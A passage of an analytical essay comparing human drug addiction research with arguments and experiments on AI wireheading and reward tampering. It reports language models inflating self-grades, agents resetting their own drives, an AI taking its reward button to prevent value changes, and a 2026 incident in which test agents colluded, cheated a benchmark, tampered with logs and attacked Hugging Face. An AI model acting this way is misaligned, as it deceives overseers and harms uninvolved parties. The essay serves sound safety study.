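The six-hour rats took more and more cocaine while their reward systems became less sensitive, which is nearly the opposite of sinking into bliss. This loss of sensitivity gives addicts a reason to keep increasing their dose that a reward maximizer doesn't have. A reward of 1 adds as much to the AI's total on the thousandth day as on the first, apart from any discounting. Many training methods compare each reward with the reward the agent expected, so the agent soon stops learning from a constant reward. This resembles tolerance, but it affects what the agent learns and doesn't change the total it is trying to maximize. An AI that kept trying to raise its reward would do so because its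 reward had no upper limit.

Withdrawal is the illness that follows when a dependent person stops taking a drug. Symptoms of heroin withdrawal include sweating, irritability and trouble sleeping, and people often take another dose to end them. An AI whose reward fell from 1 to 0 would be worse off by its own standard, but it would not become ill. Designers could make the AI's situation more like withdrawal by giving it a negative reward whenever its normal reward stopped. That would strengthen its reason to prevent interruptions, though a patient reward maximizer already has a reason to prevent them.

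Craving can outlast withdrawal and even grow. When experimenters withheld methamphetamine from rats, the rats sought it harder two weeks later, whereas Shizgal's rat lay down and yawned soon after the current at the lever stopped. In this respect, the drug evidence supports the seizure prediction better than the electrode evidence does. However, Bostrom's AI acts on calculation and does not need craving to motivate it.

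Of the effects of drugs, intoxication has the weakest counterpart in AI. Heroin makes people drowsy because it acts on the same brain that does their thinking, whereas a larger reward does not by itself slow an AI down.

### How far ahead addicts plan

The seizure prediction needs an agent that will give up reward now, or at least take trouble now, to protect reward much later. Psychologists measure this willingness with questions such as whether someone would prefer $50 today or $100 in three weeks. They often fit the answers to the formula

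V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the amount, D is the delay in days and V is what the delayed amount is worth to the person now. The discount rate k measures impatience. A reward loses half its value after a delay of 1/k days.

A classic study is by Madden and colleagues (1997), *Impulsive and Self-Control Choices in Opioid-Dependent Patients and Non-Drug-Using Control Participants*. They found that the patients discounted delayed money more steeply than people who did not use drugs, and discounted delayed heroin more steeply still. *White matter signatures of addiction diverge across opioids, cannabis and nicotine* gives average rates for four groups, and the last column follows from them:

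| Group | Average k | Delay that halves a reward's value |
|---|---|---|
| Opioid dependence | 0.084 | 12 days |
| Nicotine dependence | 0.061 | 16 days |
| Cannabis dependence | 0.052 | 19 days |
| Healthy controls | 0.045 | 22 days |

Only the opioid group differed significantly from the controls. A few very impatient people raised the averages, so the researchers compared the groups on a logarithmic scale, where the typical rate in the opioid group was almost three times that of the controls. The groups still overlapped a good deal, and addiction evidently differs from drug to drug.

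Even the controls seem impatient compared with the AI that Bostrom has in mind. In the earlier example of an AI deciding whether to spend a month on defences, the patient AI took 19 years to discount a reward by half. An AI that took 12 days, like the average opioid patient, would not have built the defences if doing so meant going without reward.

The formula also differs from the fixed discount factor of a standard reward maximizer. At the opioid group's average rate, a reward a year away keeps about 3% of its value, whereas a fixed discount factor that halved the value every 12 days would leave less than a billionth. People with addictions may therefore care slightly about the distant future even when they are very impatient about the next few weeks.

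This pattern can make a person's plans unstable. Suppose someone with a k of 0.084 can have $50 now or $100 in 20 days. The $100 is worth about $37 to them now, so they take the $50. Sixty days earlier, the $50 would have been worth about $8 to them and the $100 about $13, so they would have planned to wait. Such a person can sincerely plan to give up a drug next month and then take it when the day comes. They also have a reason to let somebody else hold the supply, much as the woman with the thalamic electrode begged her family to limit her access. With a fixed discount factor, the agent ranks two such rewards the same way however far off they are, so it would never need protection from its later choices.

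Withdrawal may make this impatience worse. *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting*, a review, describes a study by Giordano and colleagues of 13 outpatients who had been dependent on opioids for 12 years on average. They answered the questions two hours after a dose of buprenorphine, a medicine that prevents withdrawal, and again five days after a dose, when it had worn off. During withdrawal they discounted both money and heroin more steeply, at each of three amounts from $100 to $10,000. Another 13 people started the study but did not finish it, and other studies of deprivation have had mixed results. If Giordano's result holds up, addicts look least far ahead when they most urgently need a dose, whereas the seizure prediction requires an AI to plan especially well when its reward is under threat.

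Impatience may also come before the addiction. *Impulsive decision-making predicts the course of substance-related and addictive disorders* followed 338 people aged 19 to 27 for a year and found that steeper discounting of future rewards at the start predicted worsening substance-use symptoms. Impatience can also persist after people stop. In *Neurocognitive Impulsivity in Opiate Users at Different Lengths of Abstinence*, both groups of abstinent users discounted more steeply than controls, although group membership explained only about 8% of the variation. These studies can't show how much of the impatience is cause and how much is effect. But if some of it was there beforehand, it isn't simply an effect of very strong reward, and there is no reason to expect wireheading to make an AI impatient. The AI's discount factor would depend on its design and training.

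An AI that resembled a heroin addict would work hard, and perhaps dishonestly, to get its next reward, but it would be bad at any plan that took years to produce results. It would be more worrying than an idle machine but much less so than the one Bostrom describes.

### Compulsion or choice

How much an addict resembles an agent that calculates depends on whether addiction is a compulsion or a choice, which is an old dispute. The most famous evidence comes from a study that the US government commissioned in 1971, when it feared that many soldiers would come home from Vietnam addicted. Lee Robins selected 450 enlisted men at random from those who returned that September, and another 450 who had tested positive for opiates. Her team interviewed 95% of the men 8 to 12 months later and collected urine samples from nearly all of them.

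According to Hall and Weier's summary, 34% of the veterans in the random sample had used heroin in Vietnam, and about 20% had used it enough to have withdrawal symptoms lasting at least two days. In their first year back home, 10% used heroin and just under 1% became addicted again. Points, a website on the history of drugs, gives a relapse rate of 5% after one year. The figures are compatible because 1% of all the veterans is 5% of the fifth who had been addicted.

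*What the Infamous Heroin Study Said*, a blog post that goes back to Robins's own account, says people usually conclude that addiction, even to heroin, must be a choice, because the vast majority of the soldiers quit when they got home. Hall and Weier point out that writers with opposite theories cite the same study, including Alan Leshner, who argued in 1997 that addiction is a brain disease, and Sally Satel and Scott Lilienfeld, who criticized such explanations in *Brainwashed* (2013).

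There are good reasons to be careful with the popular lesson. Most men who used heroin in Vietnam used it for less than a year, and few injected it. In American studies of the time, more than 90% of treated heroin addicts relapsed within a year, and the few re-addicted veterans who sought treatment did just as badly. Some veterans seem to have replaced heroin with alcohol, and by the three-year follow-up over a third of the men had serious drinking problems.

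Those who explain addiction as compulsion can point to the mice that kept pressing despite the shocks, and to the finding that strengthening one set of brain connections was enough to produce this behaviour. The second finding is weaker evidence than it may seem, because any lasting preference, including a sensible one, must have some physical basis in the brain.

People who think addiction involves choice can cite contingency management, a treatment that rewards patients for staying off drugs. If a modest payment can change what an addict does, the behaviour is not involuntary in the way a seizure or reflex is. *What does a dollar mean to you?* proposes combining such payments with rewards that patients value for their own sake, though it calls the idea hypothetical. It cites a 2021 experiment by Venniro and colleagues in which every rat always chose company over the drug, unless the company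 came after a long delay or with a punishment.

The shock experiments test whether an animal keeps taking a drug when it is punished for doing so, while the second lever tests whether it will give up the unpunished drug for something better. The same animal could ignore the shocks and still take the alternative. Venniro's results suggest that many would, since rats with high addiction scores gave up the drug for company, just as the other rats did. In newer research, the superior colliculus study examines which circuits make some mice persist under punishment, and the study of social reward tests whether company can suppress the search for cocaine or heroin after a period without the drug.

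If addiction is mostly compulsion, an addict keeps taking a drug after it has stopped serving anything they want. A machine like that would repeat whatever had brought reward before, and would be unlikely to work out a defence against a new threat. If addiction is mostly choice, an addict weighs the options, as a reward maximizer does, but the drug is only one of the things they consider. Most of the veterans told Robins's interviewers that heroin was easy to get where they lived, but nine in ten stayed away from it. They said they were afraid of addiction, illness and arrest, and that their friends and families strongly disapproved.

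## Whether an agent would start wireheading at all

The idle prediction and the seizure prediction both describe an AI that has already taken control of its reward. But drugs give us a reason to doubt that an AI would ever do this. Most people know that heroin feels very good and could find some if they tried, but they don't want to take it. An AI might likewise understand how to raise its own reward and not do it, in which case neither prediction would apply.

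### Refusing the pill

People who turn down heroin usually say that it would ruin their lives. They judge the drug by its effect on the things they care about now, such as their work and families, even though they might care about little except heroin afterwards. Several writers on AI expect machines to reason the same way.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, considers a chess machine that counts its wins. If its goal were the count itself, it would just keep increasing the count, which Omohundro compares to a rat pressing its lever and an alcoholic drinking. But a machine whose goal was to win games would work out how many it would win after any change to itself, and a version that spent its time increasing the count would win none. Omohundro concludes, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, that such a machine would work hard to avoid becoming a wirehead.

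Yampolskiy also quotes an example from Yudkowsky, in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want anyone to die and foresees that the pill would make him more likely to kill, so he refuses it. He would approve of killing after taking the pill, but he makes the decision before taking it. Yudkowsky infers that rational agents will ordinarily change themselves only in ways that preserve their goals.

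Hibbard gives much the same reason for not being a meth addict. He can predict from his model of the world, which includes himself, that taking up methamphetamine would change his motives until he no longer valued his health or his relationship with his wife. He values both now, so he counts the change as a bad consequence. He proposes building AI the same way, with goals that refer to the agent's model of the world rather than to a reward signal. Such an agent needs an accurate model, but Hibbard points out that an inaccurate one would cause much simpler failures than wireheading, just as someone who mistook a pistol for a hair dryer might shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

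An agent might also fool itself through its senses, such as by holding a false picture in front of its camera. The AI researcher Daniel Dewey, whom Yampolskiy quotes, argues that a properly designed goal takes the reliability of the sensors into account. An agent with such a goal has a record of interfering with the camera, so it stops treating the camera's pictures as evidence about the world and gains nothing from them.

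According to Tomasik (2014), whether an agent wireheads may depend on when it evaluates an action. Suppose an agent considers rewriting its code so that it always reports the highest possible reward. If it rates this plan with the code it would have afterwards, the plan gets the highest possible rating. If it uses its present code, and that code rates states of the world, the plan gets a low rating, because the rewritten agent would stop trying to improve the world.

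Evaluating a wireheading plan beforehand, with its present code, isn't enough to make an agent refuse it. If the agent's present goal is to receive reward, it could still approve the plan, because the plan does bring more reward. The refusal arguments apply to agents with goals about the world, and they don't establish whether an AI trained with rewards would have such goals.

It isn't obvious that people refuse heroin because of goals like these either. Someone who cared only about their own pleasure could refuse it too, because addiction often brings years of illness and withdrawal. A better test would use a drug without these harms. Tomasik discusses a version of the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine that would make you believe that you, your family and the world were all perfectly happy when they were not. He thinks people would refuse to use it because they would no longer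 be around to care for their children and friends. If he is right, they want more than good experiences.

But the machine is imaginary, and pleasure also matters to people. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) suspects that most people would choose the pleasure of eating a pizza without the pizza over a pizza without the pleasure, unless they really needed the food.

### People who take drugs anyway

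Understanding what a drug does doesn't always stop people from taking it. Yampolskiy explains this by arguing that people have no explicit reward function and choose their goals arbitrarily, so for someone without a real goal, wireheading is as reasonable as anything else. He thinks that people devoted to a cause, such as Gandhi and Mother Teresa, are less likely to take drugs, and that people become more likely to after achieving a big ambition or losing a child. In support, he cites research by Satoshi Kanazawa and Josephine Hellberg which found that more intelligent people are more likely to experiment with drugs. He reasons that a more intelligent agent without a fixed goal will explore more.

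That research is about trying drugs, whereas the puzzle is mainly why people keep taking them. Curiosity could lead someone with firm goals to try a drug once. Part of the explanation is also nearly circular. Yampolskiy writes that people with a goal they would not give up for anything are essentially immune to wireheading. If we can identify these people only by the fact that they never gave it up, the claim can't be wrong.

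The addiction research only partly fits his explanation. The war may have cut Robins's veterans off from their usual goals, as Yampolskiy might say, but heroin was also much cheaper in Vietnam than at home. Other people with addictions still have goals that conflict with drug use. They plan to stop, then change their minds when the drug is close at hand. An AI with a fixed discount factor would not reverse its decisions like this. Human addiction is therefore weak evidence that an AI with goals about the world would abandon those goals.

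Yampolskiy's other objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that Gandhi knows exactly what the pill does, while a person who finds a pill in real life does not. If an AI correctly predicted the effects of changing itself 99% of the time, one change in a hundred would go wrong. Yampolskiy argues that a machine making trillions of decisions a second would therefore go astray as soon as it started running.

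This treats every decision the AI makes as a decision to change itself. If the AI makes n changes, each with an independent 1% chance of corrupting its goals, the chance that its goals survive is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% after 100 changes and almost zero after 1,000. But if a second, independent check catches 99% of the mistakes the first one misses, the risk per change falls to 0.01%, and the AI's goals have about a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 changes. The AI could also refuse any change it didn't understand, just as most people don't take pills they can't identify. A cautious AI would improve more slowly, so the objection is strongest when AIs have to change quickly to keep up with rivals.

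### Knowing about a reward and having had it

In *AGI and Wireheading*, the participant who described the calculating man uses a theory of the human brain to explain how training with rewards could produce an agent that cares about something other than reward. In this theory, the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions, learn which patterns of brain activity came before a reward, but not what the patterns mean. Someone who has never stimulated their own brain may know that it would be intensely rewarding. But the thought "I am going to do it now" has never come before a reward, so the basal ganglia give it little support. Once the person has tried it, the thought has been followed by a reward, and the basal ganglia promote it all the time. A person who only knows about a reward therefore desires it weakly, but experiencing it once can make that desire strong.

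The participant then imagines an AI that learns in the same way and gets reward in proportion to the money it earns. Its computer stores the reward as a number at a certain memory address. The argument goes as follows:

1. Early in training, the AI forms a concept of money and learns that earning money comes before reward, so it starts to want money.
2. Much later, it learns enough about computers to see that its reward also equals the number at that address. Both descriptions fit everything it has experienced.
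3. The AI's wants change only when a reward differs from what it predicted. It already predicts its reward correctly from the money it earns, so the number in memory gets no credit.
4. Changing the number would break the link between money and reward. But the AI would have to decide to do this while it still wanted money, and it might foresee that it would stop earning afterwards.
5. If it changes the number anyway, by mistake or out of curiosity, reward arrives without money. The old prediction fails, the number gets the credit, and the AI starts to want a high number.

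How much a single exposure matters depends on the size of the reward. In a simple version of this kind of learning, each experience changes the prediction by

α × (reward − prediction)

where α is the learning rate, say 0.1. Suppose the AI has learned that earning money brings a reward of 1. It then tampers for the first time and gives itself a reward of 10. Its prediction for tampering jumps from 0 to 1, as high as its prediction for earning money, and a second try raises it to 1.9. If no reward could exceed 1, the first try would raise the prediction only to 0.1, and further tries could never lift it above 1. A single exposure is therefore much more dangerous when tampering brings far more reward than the task does.

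The participant expects developers to discover very quickly that they can't give a "baby" AI easy access to its reward channel, because it would try wireheading immediately and then do nothing else. The participant says "maybe, maybe not" about whether an intelligent "adult" AI would wirehead if it got access later.

Turner makes a similar argument about policy-gradient methods, a kind of reinforcement learning. In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the processes in the robot's network that led it to do this, and those processes mostly concern trash. Later the robot works out what the button does and considers pressing it. Pressing the button would make the robot more inclined to press it again, but its training has given it no reason to want that. Turner thinks the word "reward" misleads people because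 it suggests something pleasant, and he proposes "cognition-updater" instead.

One reply is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for animals that pass on their genes, yet didn't produce animals with that goal. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever reliably goes along with it, such as putting trash away. Another reply relies on mathematical proofs that some learning methods always find the behaviour that brings the most reward. Turner points out that a person who learned this way would eventually cross the world to take cocaine if it was rewarding enough. He argues that the proofs don't apply to real agents, because an agent that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

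Turner accepts that a robot that bumped into its button early in training would become more likely to press it again. He recommends keeping the button away until the robot can foresee the effects, just as one would keep cocaine away from a baby. He also accepts that some people care strongly about reward for its own sake. An AI could turn out like them, but he does not expect this by default.

The argument depends on what the agent is thinking when the reward arrives. Turner's robot starts with no concept of reward, but a language model is trained on a lot of text about it, including stories of AIs that seek it, before anyone trains the model with rewards. Training with rewards might therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the first step. Turner wrote that he had not yet analysed this case. In 2023 he added a note saying that his essay addressed model-free methods, in which the agent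 doesn't plan with a model of the world. An AI that chose its actions by predicting their future reward might predict that tampering would bring more reward without ever having tried it.

An AI that didn't want reward might still take over the button. Turner's colleague Quintin Pope remarks in a footnote that it would probably want control of the button to stop people from changing its values. It would then be doing what the seizure prediction describes, but with a motive unlike an addict's.

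### The delusion box

The agent in Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper can start wireheading without having tried it first, because they define it as a reward maximizer instead of training it. The delusion box lets it alter its observations, including its reward, so it can work out in advance that using the box will bring more reward. According to Hibbard, Ring and Orseau show that reinforcement learning agents will choose to wirehead. Yampolskiy recounts that, in a companion paper, they also considered an agent whose only goal was to preserve its original code, and that this agent never chose to modify itself.

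David Africa and Hans Ting prove a simple result of this kind in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. Tampering always brings 1, while honest work brings at most r, which is less than 1. Tampering at every step is then worth

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

which is the most that any agent could get. Working honestly for one step and then tampering forever is worth at most r + γ / (1 − γ). Tampering straight away is therefore better by at least 1 − r.

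This difference doesn't depend on the discount factor, so patient and impatient reward maximizers both start tampering at once. Patience matters a great deal to whether a reward maximizer would defend its reward, but the proof doesn't show what an agent would do if people threatened its supply. It assumes that the agent can tamper in every state, so nobody can ever take the option away and the agent has nothing to defend.

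Turner could accept both results. He agrees that AIXI, a theoretical agent that explicitly maximizes reward, would kill people and then wirehead forever unless its reward were constant, but he denies that training produces agents like AIXI. Settling this disagreement requires looking at trained agents.

### Tests on trained agents

In an early experiment, reported in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) trained agents to play Snake, a game in which a snake grows whenever it eats a seed and dies if it runs into a wall or itself. They added a "drug" fruit that gave more reward than a seed but also made the snake grow more, which made the rest of the game harder. In one version the drug gave 1.5 times the reward of a seed and four times the growth; in another, it gave six times the reward and eight times the growth. For comparison,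 they trained agents in a version where the drug had no effect.

The agents with a rewarding drug scored worse than those in the comparison group. They also ate slightly more drugs than seeds, though the difference wasn't significant. Behzadan and colleagues derived a sufficient condition for addiction and wrote that the sixfold reward met it. By their formula, however, a drug on their 8-by-8 grid would meet the condition only if its reward were more than 55 times that of a seed.

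The experiment also leaves out the most distinctive part of the theory behind it. In a 2004 model by the neuroscientist David Redish, cocaine causes a surge of dopamine that signals "better than expected" however well the brain has learned to expect the drug, so the value of taking it keeps rising. The drug in the game was only a larger reward, which an agent can learn to predict. The agents didn't idle, seize anything or tamper with their reward channel. They are most like the rats that missed their only meal of the day to press a lever, since they took an immediate reward and lost more later as a result.

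Africa and Ting gave language models direct control of their reward. They trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles. In one condition, an outside measure of accuracy determined the reward. In another, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In a third, which allowed wireheading, the model's grade was its reward. Each training run lasted 500 rounds.

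When Llama's own grades determined its reward on the summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. With outside grading, both were around 0.20. Control of the reward explains only part of the gap, because the models were overconfident even when their grades didn't affect the reward. In that case, grades on summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.55, compared with about 0.92 when they determined the reward. The inflation was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20.

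Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic right while it inflated its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model may treat honest work and tampering as two sources of reward that add up. But correct answers earned no extra reward in this condition, so it seems more likely that Mistral could already do the arithmetic and that nothing in its training removed that ability.

These results resemble the prediction of idleness in one respect, since Llama became useless at summarizing while it gave itself nearly full marks. But it still produced a summary and a grade in every round, and it had no opportunity to protect its reward. The results don't show that either model wanted reward. As Turner says, training strengthened whatever came before a high reward, which in this condition was a high grade.

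In most such experiments, tampering is the best way to get reward. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested a reward for which it isn't. His agents moved around a small grid where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Each agent had three artificial needs, which it could relieve by seeing something new, picking up an object or opening a door. Every need started at 0.5 and grew over time, up to a maximum of 1. The agent's total drive, D, was the sum of the squares of its needs, so it started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. At each step the agent received a reward equal to the fall in its drive. Over a whole episode these rewards add up to

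(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … = D₀ − D at the end

which can't exceed 0.75. Reaching the goal brought a separate reward of up to 1, with more for finishing quickly.

Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that set all three needs to zero. Agents with this reset action learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it. In a second task, agents learned in 0 of 20 runs with the reset and 20 of 20 without it. The next table gives his results for one version of the first task, including runs in which each use of the reset reduced the agent's reward.

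| Rewards and actions available | Runs that learned the task |
|---|---|
| Reward for reaching the goal only | 11 of 20 |
| Goal and needs, no reset | 20 of 20 |
| Goal and needs, free reset | 1 of 20 |
| Goal and needs, reset costs 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| Goal and needs, reset costs 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| Goal and needs, reset costs 1 | 20 of 20 |

The needs helped agents learn when they could relieve them only by acting on the world, but did more harm than good when agents could reset them without penalty. A penalty of 0.1 for resetting was enough to get agents to perform the task again. This surprised Metoyer, who had predicted that only about 3 of the 20 runs would succeed.

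The agents with a free reset also fell well short of maximizing their own reward. They collected 93–96% of the satisfaction available from their needs, for a discounted total of about 0.7. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the grid and found that an agent could get at least 1.46 in every one by using the reset once or twice and then reaching the goal.

Of these experiments, Metoyer's comes closest to the prediction that agents would idle, because its agents kept their needs satisfied and left the task undone. But they acted almost at random for more than 600 steps rather than resting, often picking up the key and seldom opening the door. Most had never learned the task. Of 77 runs in which an agent found the goal but later failed, only 7 showed partial learning before the decline. Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that an agent acting at random already keeps its needs low by occasionally hitting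 the reset, so the rare reward for reaching the goal has little influence on what it learns.

This supports the warning about giving a "baby" AI access to its reward channel, since Metoyer's agents could use the reset from their first step. The experiment doesn't test the claim about an "adult", which would require an agent to learn the task before getting the reset. The results also come from only two simple tasks and one learning algorithm, and the agents never faced a threat to their supply of reward, so they had no occasion to seize anything.

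A study by Carson Denison and colleagues, which Metoyer cites, comes closer to testing an "adult". They trained language models on tasks that the models could cheat at, and some models went on to tamper with their own reward, though only a handful of times in tens of thousands of trials. This suggests that experience with easier kinds of cheating can lead a model to tamper with its reward, but seldom does.

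### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that studies the abilities and risks of AI systems, investigated why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

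The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in separate computing environments. Greenblatt (2026), the contractor, writes in a summary that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorized message board. Within four hours, they found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 700 agents took part in the attack, and METR concluded that they did so to learn how the scoring program worked.

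In the attack, the agents went to great trouble in the outside world so that they could tamper, much as Olds's rats crossed an electrified grid for brain stimulation. This does not fit the idle prediction or the assumption behind the *Lebowski* argument, that an AI will choose tampering because it is easier than acting on the world. The agents also harmed a company that had nothing to do with their task, which is part of what makes the seizure prediction alarming.

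Even so, these agents were trying to get a good score they didn't yet have, whereas the AI in Bostrom's argument already has its reward and acts to keep it coming. An agent that only wants a good score has no further use for an attack once the scoring program accepts its answer. It's also unclear whether these agents cared about reward at all, since an agent might try to pass a test because someone told it to, and test scores aren't always used in training. The agents' transcripts are an imperfect guide to their motives, because 7% of those the investigators examined were spoofed.
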